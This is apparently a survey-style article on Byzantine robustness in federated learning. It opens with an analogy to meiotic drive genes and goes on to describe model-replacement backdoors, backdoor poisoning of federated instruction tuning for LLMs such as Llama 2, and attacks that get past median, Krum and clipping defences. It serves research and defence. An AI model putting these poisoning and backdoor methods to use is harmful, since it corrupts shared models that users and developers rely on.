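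The parliament argument predicts that any strong driver that harms its carriers will not last long, and some drivers fit this well. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes Paris, an X-chromosome driver in *Drosophila simulans*. It spread from southeast Africa over about two decades, and populations it reached soon had far more females than males. Suppressors followed a few years later and restored a normal sex ratio in each population.

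The Sex-Ratio chromosome (SR), a driving X chromosome in *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, has had a very different history. A male that carries it has only daughters, because his Y-bearing sperm fail. SR is more than a million years old. Its frequency reaches about 30% near the border between the United States and Mexico and falls further north, and it is absent in Canada. This pattern has hardly changed since the 1930s. Geneticists found no suppressors in large studies in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s, which should have revealed any that existed.

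Price and colleagues consider possible explanations for why no common suppressor of SR has been found. The searches were probably thorough enough to have found one. SR is harmful, since its carriers produce fewer sperm, and a shortage of males makes sons especially valuable to the rest of the genome. The species can evolve suppressors, because a related subspecies in Colombia has completely suppressed a younger driver called Overdrive. Bad luck is unlikely, because the species has hundreds of thousands of flies and several generations a year, and the right mutation has had a million years to occur.

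Price and colleagues favour the idea that SR has become unusually hard to suppress. Its inversions lock together more than 2,100 genes. If suppressors did appear in the past, SR may have gained further genes that defeated them. A suppressor that no longer worked would only have reduced its carriers' fitness, so it would have disappeared. A new suppressor would then have to overcome all the genes SR had gained at once. But Price and colleagues also point out that if the old suppressors have gone, the genes that defeated them are no longer useful and ought to decay.

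Later work gives the idea some support. Edvalson and Larracuente discuss an experiment in which Bladen and colleagues bred SR into the Colombian subspecies and found that most of the sons were sterile. SR may be killing all the sperm in these flies, including those that carry it, because the flies lack a suppressor that evolved further north in an earlier round of the conflict. In *Drive, suppression and escape from suppression of a selfish chromosome* (2026), Ridges, Bladen and colleagues reconstructed SR's evolutionary history and concluded that past suppression and escape have probably shaped its complex structure.

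If they are right, the parliament of genes did produce suppressors of SR, but SR outlasted them. This is compatible with Scott and West's model, in which long-term distortion depends on how easily suppressors arise. Scott and West claim only that strong distortion should be unusual. But SR's survival weakens the claim that a driver's strength leads to its removal, because SR is about as strong as a driver can be.

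SR also hasn't taken over. A population in which every X chromosome was SR would have no males, and laboratory populations have died out this way. In the wild, something must offset SR's advantage, by different amounts in different places. One candidate is competition between males, because females often mate more than once and SR males have fewer sperm.

The *t*-haplotype in mice, a driving version of part of chromosome 17, is a similar case. It too appears very old, and geneticists have found no suppressors of its drive. Earlier models predicted it would be much more common than it is. Larracuente and colleagues report that a newer model by Birand and colleagues, which includes the animals' ecology, matches the low frequencies observed in the field.

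## How much can one dishonest contributor change an averaged model?

Federated averaging doesn't limit how much one contributor can change the model, because a contributor with a small weighting can compensate by sending an update with larger values. By contrast, a meiotic driver, a gene that biases its own inheritance, can at most double its share of a carrier's eggs or sperm, from half to all.

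### Where the word "Byzantine" comes from

Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may send anything at all. The term comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982, reprinted in 2019), which asks how computers can reach agreement when faulty parts give conflicting information to the rest. The paper illustrates this with generals of the Byzantine army who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, while traitors among them try to prevent agreement.

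The traitors in the story stand for broken machines. An algorithm that tolerates anything a traitor might send also tolerates anything a fault might produce, so its designer doesn't need to know the cause. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues applied this idea to training in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017). The published version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data alongside deliberate attacks as causes of Byzantine behaviour. The term describes what the server must tolerate, whatever the contributor's motive. Someone with biased local data may be honest, like the phone owner who writes in two languages.

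### Why no weighted average is safe

Suppose ten contributors each propose a change to one weight, and the server takes the plain average. Nine honest contributors send +1 and the tenth sends −19. The sum is 9 − 19 = −10, so the average is −1 and the weight decreases by 1. It would have increased by 1 if the tenth contributor had also sent +1.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that one Byzantine contributor can do this for any result it likes and any fixed weighting. Write the aggregation rule as

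$$F = \lambda_1 V_1 + \lambda_2 V_2 + \dots + \lambda_n V_n,$$

where $V_i$ is contributor $i$'s update and $\lambda_i$, which is never zero, is how heavily the server counts it. Let contributor $n$ be Byzantine, and let $U$ be the result it wants.

1. The other contributors together add $S = \lambda_1 V_1 + \dots + \lambda_{n-1} V_{n-1}$ to the result.
2. To reach $U$, contributor $n$ has to supply the difference, $U - S$.
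3. The server will multiply its update by $\lambda_n$, so it sends $(U - S)/\lambda_n$.
4. The server computes $S + \lambda_n (U - S)/\lambda_n = U$.

In the example, $S$ is 0.9, $U$ is −1 and $\lambda_n$ is 0.1, so the contributor sends (−1 − 0.9)/0.1 = −19. If $\lambda_n$ were smaller, the contributor would have to send a number larger in magnitude. Setting $\lambda_n$ to zero would stop the attack, but the server would need to know which contributor was Byzantine.

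The proof assumes that the Byzantine contributor knows what everyone else is sending. This is rarely true in practice, but an estimate can be nearly as effective. If the other nine had sent 1.1 instead of 1, the −19 would still have produced −0.91. A contributor that only wants to ruin the round can send an enormous number without knowing what the others sent. A more important limitation is that the proof covers only one round. In the next round, honest contributors start from the altered weights and begin to pull them back. To have a lasting effect, an attacker must either keep being selected or make a change that honest training doesn't undo.

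### Wrecking, shifting and backdoors

Some attackers try to make the model worse at everything. A collapse in accuracy is easy to notice, but a small drop may not be. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that would have reached 85% accuracy but ends up between 78 and 82%. A competitor could profit from that drop, and the developer might never learn that 85% was possible.

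Dishonest contributors can shift the model, changing how it treats particular inputs or whose data it fits best, sometimes without submitting false numbers. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 15 attacks and 17 defences, describes a "mimic" attack in which dishonest contributors send copies of one honest contributor's update. The average then counts that update several times, which reduces everyone else's influence. This is a form of capture even though each copy is a good update on its own.

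A backdoor adds a response to a trigger without otherwise changing the model's behaviour, so routine tests of accuracy on ordinary inputs are unlikely to reveal it. The trigger may be an artificial mark that someone has to add to the input, or something that already occurs in the world, such as an unusual car colour.

### Model replacement

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) described an attack they called model replacement. The attacker trains a full model that does the normal task well but also has a backdoor, then scales up the difference between this model and the current shared one by about as much as the averaging will shrink it. Late in training, the honest updates largely cancel out, so the average is close to the attacker's model.

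The attack was tested on two tasks. In the first, 100 simulated participants trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, with ten participants selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. In the second, each of 83,293 Reddit users served as a participant, with 100 selected per round, and the model learned to predict the next word. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

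When the server selected one attacker in one round, the backdoor's success rate immediately rose to almost 100%, and accuracy on the main task did not fall. The backdoor then faded at a rate that depended on the trigger. Even a word backdoor that the researchers considered poor lasted more than 20 rounds. Triggers resembling the honest participants' data faded sooner, probably because ordinary training overwrote them.

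The paper also compares model replacement with an attacker who only trains on false data. On the photographs, model replacement with 1% of participants did as well as data poisoning with 20%. On Reddit, model replacement needed 0.01% of participants, about eight people, to average a 50% success rate over 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed 2.5%, about 2,000 people, though the paper's introduction gives a figure of 400. The small number for model replacement makes sense if one selection produces most of the effect, because with eight attackers among 83,293 participants, the server has about a 62% chance of picking at least one within 100 rounds.

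The "almost 100%" figure for photographs comes from a narrow test. The researchers measured the backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three images, and arranged the data so that no honest participant had pictures with the trigger. They report that the attack also works without that arrangement, but the model loses the backdoor faster.

Many federated systems protect privacy with secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server see only the combined update. This also helps an attacker, because the server can't spot an oversized contribution or trace it to anyone.

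Later work has repeated the basic result with more attackers. In *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, an attacker controlling 10% of the contributors used model replacement on two language models, both small by current standards. The backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, even 200 rounds after the attack stopped. One model lost over three percentage points of ordinary accuracy when the attack began, then recovered. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes, however, that a lone attacker's backdoor can disappear as training continues, and describes model replacement as effective but less realistic.

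### Federated fine-tuning of large language models

Organisations that fine-tune a large language model together usually keep its original weights fixed. Each trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and a server averages the adapters.

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested this with ten contributors and two seven-billion-weight models, Vicuna and Llama 2. All the contributors were honest, but some unknowingly trained on poisoned examples that an outsider had planted in public or crowd-sourced data. The backdoor's trigger was either a meaningless string of letters or the ordinary word "Firstly".

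With the poisoning rate held at 10%, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when one contributor in ten had poisoned data, and more than 60% of the time when four in ten did. When every contributor had poisoned data, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time with 2% of each contributor's examples poisoned, and about 95% with 6% poisoned, with only a slight loss of accuracy on normal questions. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to poisoned examples pushing all the affected updates in the same direction, so that their effects add up while other differences between contributors cancel out.

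*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also tested groups of ten contributors, some of them dishonest. In one test, the dishonest contributors tried to make Llama 2 give negative answers whenever a trigger appeared. With plain averaging and up to four dishonest contributors, five versions of the attack succeeded 44 to 92% of the time with the trigger and at most 3% of the time without it.

Those figures need some caution because the models seem to have been working very badly. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of about 256,000 for plain averaging. Perplexity is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between at each word fragment, and none of the three models they used has a vocabulary that large, so random guessing would have scored better. The figures therefore don't show a backdoor hidden in a model that otherwise works well. The attempts to make the models answer forbidden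 questions are also hard to interpret as backdoors, because under plain averaging the attacks usually succeeded about as often without the trigger as with it.

The low success rate for a lone contributor in Zhao and colleagues' results doesn't contradict the 2018 results, because neither Zhao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested the strongest attack a Byzantine contributor could make. Zhao and colleagues' contributors all followed the training procedure. Chen and colleagues' attackers magnified their updates by a factor of 1.2, but replacing a plain average of ten updates would take a factor of about ten.

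### False updates and false data

A contributor that sends a false update can send any numbers it wants. One that poisons its data still runs the normal training procedure, so it can send only what that procedure produces. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this limit with the function $\max(x, y)$. Its slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no data could produce a slope of 5. In Gboard's newer design, phones upload examples, so a hijacked phone is limited in the same way.

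A Byzantine contributor, who can send false updates, can imitate a data poisoner by training on the poisoned data and sending the result. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved the much less obvious reverse, that a data poisoner can imitate a Byzantine contributor. Their proof covers personalised federated learning, where contributors learn models of their own while sharing information, and it requires a guarantee that enough honest data will, with high probability, produce an approximately correct model. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes the attacker as working backwards from the model it wants, making up examples labelled the way that model would label them. The guarantee that the system learns well from honest data also makes it learn well from these examples. Farhadkhani and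 colleagues concluded that known impossibility results about Byzantine contributors also apply to data poisoning, which most people consider a far more realistic threat.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found a difference between the two. Their server uses a strong robust aggregation rule instead of plain averaging, where one false update can do unlimited damage. They studied how well the resulting model handles new data by measuring its stability, meaning how much the trained model's error on any input can change if one example in the honest contributors' data is replaced. A model that depends heavily on single examples is less likely to do well on new ones.

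With $f$ dishonest contributors out of $n$, stability gets worse in proportion to

$$\frac{f}{n-f} \quad\text{for false data, and at least}\quad \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}} \quad\text{for false updates.}$$

With 30 contributors, increasing the number of dishonest ones from 10 to 14 raises the expression for false data from 0.5 to about 0.9, and the one for false updates from 1 to about 2.6. Both expressions leave out constant factors, so their growth means more than their values. They differ because Byzantine contributors, who send false updates, can watch what everyone sends and react to a tiny change in someone else's data, while a data poisoner has to choose its examples before training starts.

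The two papers are compatible. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that false data can reproduce the effect of a false update in one family of systems, while Boudou and colleagues compared the worst harm to performance on new data in another. The 2025 proof for false updates requires at least a third of the contributors to be Byzantine and assumes a convex loss (an error surface shaped like a single bowl), which neural networks don't have. It has little bearing on one attacker among thousands. The 2018 comparison of eight Reddit users with about 2,000 is more relevant to that case and suggests a large practical difference.

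### How many devices could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google argued that most published attacks assume an unrealistically large number of compromised devices. Studies of attacks that wreck a model typically used 50 to 100 contributors and assumed the attacker controlled 20 to 50% of them. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% would mean compromising 250 million phones. The researchers estimated that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of devices to supply false data, and 0.01% to send false updates, which requires breaking into the phone's software.

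Their argument is partly economic. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, or rent or build a network of hijacked ones. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, which would cost about $2.5 million to buy. The attacker would then have to avoid security software and keep the attack code working as the app changed. Anyone with that many phones and a skilled engineering team could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

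They tested the best attacks they knew of, including new ones of their own, with 1,000 to 34,000 simulated contributors. These are the accuracies they give for plain averaging at the realistic maximums:

| Task | No attack | False data, 0.1% of contributors | False updates, 0.01% of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
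| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust. That seems fair for false data but generous for false updates, which caused losses of 9 or 10 points on two of the three tasks. Elsewhere they describe a smaller drop as significant for a real product. Their detailed results for handwritten characters differ from the summary, showing losses of about 5 points from false data and 2 from false updates. When the server limited the size of each update, the losses at these attacker shares fell to 1 point or less.

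Plain averaging does well in these tests because the server rarely selects an attacker. If 0.01% of contributors are compromised and the server picks 50 per round, it will pick a compromised one about once in 200 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that when this happens, a single false update stops all further learning. Their results partly hide this because they report the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, including rounds before the damage. That measure is reasonable for a developer who tests every checkpoint and can go back to a good one, but it doesn't show that averaging resists the attack.

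A round is also less likely to be free of attackers as it gets bigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real systems may use up to 5,000 devices per round. If 0.01% of devices were compromised, a round that size would include at least one attacker about 39% of the time. Protection then has to come from the limit on update size or from another change to the aggregation rule.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also leave backdoors out of their experiments. The eight Reddit users in the 2018 study were 0.01% of participants, the same share that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept as realistic for false updates. Their argument about cost still applies, because 0.01% of Gboard's phones would be 100,000 phones. But their accuracy results don't show that an attacker with that share would fail to plant a backdoor.

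There is stronger evidence that data poisoning is a poor way to wreck a model. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) found negligible accuracy loss when up to 5% of contributors had poisoned data. Even at 40%, the loss was minor as long as only about a quarter of each of those contributors' examples were poisoned. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping how much data each contributor can use removes most of the remaining risk.

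Later researchers have answered the argument about how many contributors an attacker can control in several ways. *BadSampler* (2024) accepts the limits and presents an attack designed for Shejwalkar and colleagues' realistic settings. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) considers creating fake contributors instead of hijacking real ones, and prices a fake contributor at $1 and a compromised device at $100. In a system with about 3,400 contributors and a limit on update size, 179 fake contributors reduced accuracy by 1.4 points for $179, while 170 compromised devices reduced it by 3 points for $17,000. Raising the fake share to 30% cost $1,458 and reduced accuracy by 17 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that real services would keep out fake accounts, so the disagreement is now largely about how well services can keep them out.

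*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) challenges the assumption that hijacked devices have to coordinate. In its attack, each device works out its false update alone, using only its own data and the shared models it has received. The attack got past eight defences in tests on six datasets. The attacker wouldn't need to run a command network and could spread the code with ordinary malware, but would still need as many devices. The paper cites about 20% as the share that successful attacks typically need, which is 200,000 devices in a system of a million.

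The attack in Zhao and colleagues' experiments needs no dishonest contributors. The attacker only has to get bad examples into data that honest contributors will use. This matters especially for small groups of hospitals or banks. Shejwalkar and colleagues thought false updates unlikely there, because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software. In their tests, false data also failed to wreck such a group's model. But they did not test backdoors, and a member can still download a poisoned public dataset.

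All of this evidence comes from experiments. Mouri and colleagues describe hypothetical malware that poisons Gboard, but neither they nor Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a documented poisoning of a federated system in real use. The lack of a known case fits the sceptics' view that such attacks aren't worth the trouble. But it is fairly weak evidence, because a loss of a few points or a well-made backdoor could easily go unnoticed, and secure aggregation would hide who sent the poisoned update.

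## Can a more robust way of combining updates keep dishonest contributors in check?

A single extreme update can shift a plain average by any amount, so researchers have looked for robust aggregation rules, which stay close to the honest contributors' average whatever the rest send. These rules work fairly well when honest contributors have similar data. When their data differ, as they usually do in federated learning, the rules tend to throw out honest but unusual updates, and attackers can disguise harmful updates as normal variation.

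As before, $n$ is the number of contributors and $f$ is the number of dishonest ones, including any that are merely faulty.

### Five robust rules

Suppose five contributors propose changes to one weight. Four are honest and send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which average 1.1. The fifth sends −19. The plain average of all five is −2.92, so the weight moves in the wrong direction.

The coordinate-wise median handles each weight separately. The server sorts the proposed changes and takes the middle one, which here is 1.0.

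The trimmed mean also handles each weight separately. The server drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the rest. With $f = 1$, it drops −19 and 1.5, and the average is about 0.97. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proposed both rules for this purpose, with proofs that assume every machine's data come from the same source.

Combining updates one weight at a time can let a large overall change through, because the change may be small in every weight. In a model with a million weights, moving each one by 0.01 moves the whole model a distance of 10. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers can exploit this.

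The geometric median treats each update as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. It is the point $y$ with the smallest total distance to all the updates $x_i$:

$$\arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|y - x_i\|.$$

A distant update has no more influence on $y$ than a near one, because moving $y$ slightly changes its distance to any update by at most the length of the move. With a single weight, this is the ordinary median, so the example again gives 1.0. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, proved that a method of this kind can tolerate up to just under half of the machines being dishonest. Their proof holds even if the attackers know everything about the system and different machines misbehave in each round.

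Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, picks one contributor's update and ignores the others:

1. The server measures the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ nearest others. This sum is the update's score.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score.

In the example, each update is scored against its two nearest neighbours. The update 1.0 scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, the other honest updates score between 0.10 and 0.41, and −19 scores about 792. Krum returns 1.0 because it has the lowest score. A variant called MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. With four, it returns 1.1, the average of the honest updates.

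Centred clipping limits how hard any update can pull. The server starts from a reference point $v$, often based on earlier rounds, and computes

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right).$$

An update within a distance $\tau$ of the reference $v$ counts in full, and one further away is moved straight toward $v$ until it is at distance $\tau$. With $v = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the 1.5 counts as 1.4 and the −19 counts as 0.4, so the result is 0.94.

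### How close do they get to the honest average?

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, gave what is now the standard guarantee. A rule $F$ is robust with coefficient $\kappa$ if, for any updates and any group $S$ of $n - f$ contributors,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the group's average. If $S$ is the honest group, the left-hand side is the squared distance between the output and the honest average, and the right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. The inequality has to hold for every possible group because the server doesn't know which contributors are honest. A plain average has no finite $\kappa$.

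No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. The proof by Allouah and colleagues is short, and it works well with numbers. Take ten contributors, three of them dishonest. Seven send 0 and three send 1. Two explanations fit:

1. The three who sent 1 are dishonest. All the honest updates are then 0 and their variance is 0, so the guarantee requires an output of exactly 0.
2. Three of those who sent 0 are dishonest. The honest updates are then four 0s and three 1s, with an average of 3/7 and a variance of 12/49.

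The server receives the same numbers either way, so the output has to be 0 in both cases. Under the second explanation, the squared error is 9/49, which is three-quarters of the variance. This matches the formula, since 3/(10 − 6) = 0.75.

For 100 contributors, the limit and the values of $\kappa$ that Allouah and colleagues proved for each rule are:

| | 10 dishonest | 30 dishonest | 45 dishonest |
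|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible for any rule | 0.125 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 7.9 | 149 |
| Krum | 6.8 | 10.5 | 33 |
| Median or geometric median | 5.1 | 12.3 | 121 |

As $f$ approaches half of $n$, the denominator $n - 2f$ approaches zero and the limit grows without bound. With 49 dishonest contributors out of 100, the limit is 24.5, so in the worst case even the best rule ends up about five standard deviations from the honest average. When half the contributors are dishonest, no guarantee is possible, because the server may receive two equally large groups of updates and have no way to tell which is honest.

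The table gives upper bounds on the error, and some are loose. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) tightens the bound for Krum and gives the first proof that MultiKrum, which practitioners already preferred, is robust. With 10 dishonest contributors out of 100, the paper's formulas put Krum's true $\kappa$ between about 1.2 and 6.6, and MultiKrum's between 0.5 and 2.6 when it averages the best 90 updates. MultiKrum's lower range supports the practitioners' choice, but the ranges overlap, so this doesn't prove that its $\kappa$ is lower.

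The guarantee also covers only distance, and a small distance can matter a great deal. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) studied systems that pool models' predictions instead of their updates, and showed that a pooled prediction can be close to the honest average and still give the wrong answer. If the honest average is 51% "cat" and 49% "dog", shifting two points from "cat" to "dog" changes the answer. A backdoor in a model's weights poses the same problem, because it may need only a small change in the right place.

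### Silencing an honest minority

Now suppose nine contributors are all honest, and six send +1 while three send −1. The average is 1/3, but the median is +1, so the three have no influence on the result. If those three write in a less common language, their keyboard may get worse with each round.

Krum also returns +1. Centred clipping is gentler: starting from 1/3 with $\tau = 2/3$, one step gives 0.56. The trimmed mean depends on how many dishonest contributors the server has prepared for:

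| Values dropped at each end | Result (honest average 0.33) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 |

For each extra attacker the server plans for, it removes another member of the minority. A better formula can't easily fix this, because the same nine numbers could have come from six honest contributors and three attackers, in which case +1 would have been the right answer.

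A rule designed to limit influence can even let one contributor decide the result. Allouah and colleagues prove this with an example that scales easily. A thousand honest contributors split evenly between +1 and −1, so their average is 0. One dishonest contributor then sends +1, an ordinary value. The median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1, whereas the plain average moves by only about 0.001. This is why the table's values for those three rules stay well above zero even when few contributors are dishonest.

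The effect on training follows from the same guarantee. Near a good model, the honest contributors' average gradient (the slope of their shared error) is close to zero. Let $G^2$ be a ceiling on the variance of the honest gradients, so that a larger $G$ means more heterogeneity. Allouah and colleagues proved that after $T$ steps, the best model found has a squared average gradient of at most

$$4\kappa G^2 + \frac{C}{T},$$

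where $C$ depends on the starting point and the shape of the error surface. The second term shrinks with more training and the first does not. If all the honest data were alike, $G$ would be zero and training would eventually recover from the attack. Otherwise there is a floor, which no algorithm can push below a level proportional to $(f/n)\,G^2$ in the worst case.

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, showed that part of this loss of accuracy remains when nobody attacks. The more dishonest contributors a rule can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when there are none. If a rule is built to tolerate $\hat{f}$ dishonest contributors out of $n$, its worst-case squared error without an attack is at least $\hat{f}/(n-\hat{f})$ times the variance. For nine contributors and $\hat{f} = 3$, this is half the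 variance. The trimmed mean in the example had a squared error of 4/9, which is also half the variance of 8/9, so a six-to-three split is the worst case for that rule.

The loss can be severe in practice. Deep Paper's machine-written summary of the paper describes tests without attackers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with very different data on each machine. As $\hat{f}$ rose from 0 to 7, accuracy fell from about 89% to about 40% with MultiKrum and to 10%, no better than guessing, with the trimmed mean. These figures are second-hand, but they move in the direction the theory predicts.

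### Preparing for the wrong number of attackers

The trimmed mean and Krum need an estimate $\hat{f}$ of the number of Byzantine clients, and the server rarely knows the true number $f$. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) works out how much harm a wrong estimate does.

Underestimating the number of attackers can remove all protection. Suppose seven honest contributors send +1, two attackers send −1,000, and the server trims one value from each end before averaging. One −1,000 remains, and the average is −142.

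A guess that is too high costs accuracy, but the damage has a limit. The lowest possible $\kappa$ becomes

$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n - f - \hat{f}}.$$

If 10 of 100 contributors are dishonest, this is 0.125 when the server guesses that number correctly, 0.5 when it guesses 30, and 1 when it guesses 45. Guessing too high is safer than guessing too low.

The right number also changes from round to round. If a tenth of a large population is dishonest and the server picks 50 contributors at random, it will pick five attackers on average, but about one round in eight will include eight or more. Attackers can also add to this variation deliberately. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who behave honestly in some rounds to earn trust and then all attack in the same round.

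### Small deviations

The attacks described so far used values that stand out. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can do serious damage while staying well inside the range of honest variation. The attackers use their own data to estimate the average and spread of the honest updates, then all send the same value, slightly to one side of the average.

A server that takes the median of 17 contributors' values uses the ninth-lowest. If four contributors are dishonest, they can set the median by all sending the same value, chosen so that five honest values lie below it. Those five and the attackers' four are then the nine lowest, so the median is the attackers' value. If the honest values follow a bell curve, about five of the 13 lie more than 0.29 standard deviations below the average. The attackers can therefore send the average minus 0.29 standard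 deviations, and the median will usually be at or near that value. More than three-quarters of the honest contributors are further from the average than the attackers are, so a filter that removes outliers will remove honest contributors first.

Krum does worse. Suppose the attackers make this shift in each of the model's $d$ weights, and honest updates vary independently from weight to weight with standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2d\sigma^2$. An attacker's update has little random variation, so its squared distance from an honest update is only about $1.08d\sigma^2$, and its distance from the other attackers' updates is zero. Krum scores each update by adding up its 11 smallest squared distances to other updates, then picks the update with the lowest score. An attacker's score is about $8.7d\sigma^2$ and an honest contributor's is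 about $18.3d\sigma^2$, so Krum picks an attacker's update.

A shift of 0.29 standard deviations can reverse an update late in training, when the honest average is often much smaller than the spread. If the average is +0.1 and the standard deviation is 1, a shift in the opposite direction produces −0.19, and the weight moves the wrong way. The attackers can also push in the same direction every round. Over 100 rounds, random errors of 0.29 mostly cancel and typically leave a total of about 3, while a constant push of 0.29 adds up to 29. Honest contributors will push back as the model drifts, so the error needn't grow forever, but the model can still settle in the wrong place.

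Centred clipping has a similar problem. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, showed that its output is biased when outliers lie mostly on one side, and that the bias compounds over rounds. If a fifth of contributors are dishonest and $\tau$ is set as in their analysis, one step can move the result 0.4 standard deviations away from the honest average, even if the server starts there. Their own rule ignores any update further away than $\tau$, which removes the influence of distant attackers but would also exclude an honest minority beyond that distance.

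The more honest contributors differ, the further attackers can push their updates. In the "min-max" attack, described in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024), attackers push their update as far as they can while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most different honest updates are from each other. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* found that the 2019 attack, once recalibrated for data that differ between contributors, often did more damage than attacks designed for such data.

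### Momentum, bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

All three of these methods reduce the differences between honest updates before the server applies a robust rule.

With momentum, each contributor sends a running average of its gradients:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t .$$

Here $g_t$ is the latest gradient, and $\beta$ is often 0.9. If the gradients vary because each step uses a random sample of the contributor's data, the running average reduces their standard deviation to a little under a quarter of its original value, which makes it harder for attackers to pass off harmful updates as normal variation. It doesn't remove lasting differences between contributors, so someone who always writes in two languages will still have an unusual running average.

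With bucketing, the server puts the updates into random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the group averages. This works well on the nine honest contributors. With three groups of three, the median of the group averages is exactly 1/3 unless all three −1s land in the same group, which happens once in 28 draws. But a dishonest contributor can now corrupt a whole group's average. The plain median of nine values withstands four attackers, but with three groups, two attackers in different groups can control the result. Wang and colleagues give the general result for groups of two, where the share of attackers that a rule can withstand falls from a half to a quarter.

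Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced, avoids the random draw. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. For the nine contributors with $f = 1$, each +1 becomes 0.5 and each −1 becomes 0.25, so the median is 0.5, which is much closer to 1/3 than +1 is. With $f = 3$, the six updates closest to each +1 are all +1, so the median is +1 again. Mixing therefore preserves a minority's influence only if $f$ is smaller than the number of contributors in the minority.

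In theory, mixing lowers a rule's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1).$$

This is an improvement only when fewer than about 11% of contributors are dishonest, however large $\kappa$ is. In tests it helped well beyond that. Allouah and colleagues trained models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 17 contributors whose data were very different. Four were dishonest, or 24%, and the researchers tried five attacks, including an optimised version of the 2019 one. Honest contributors used momentum throughout. The accuracies under the most damaging attack for each combination were:

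| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

Without attackers or a robust rule, accuracy was 98%, so even the best combination lost 19 points on one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. All of these figures are also optimistic, because they are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training. Mixing didn't always help. Against the 2019 attack, the geometric median reached 92% alone and 81% with mixing.

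### Newer rules and tests

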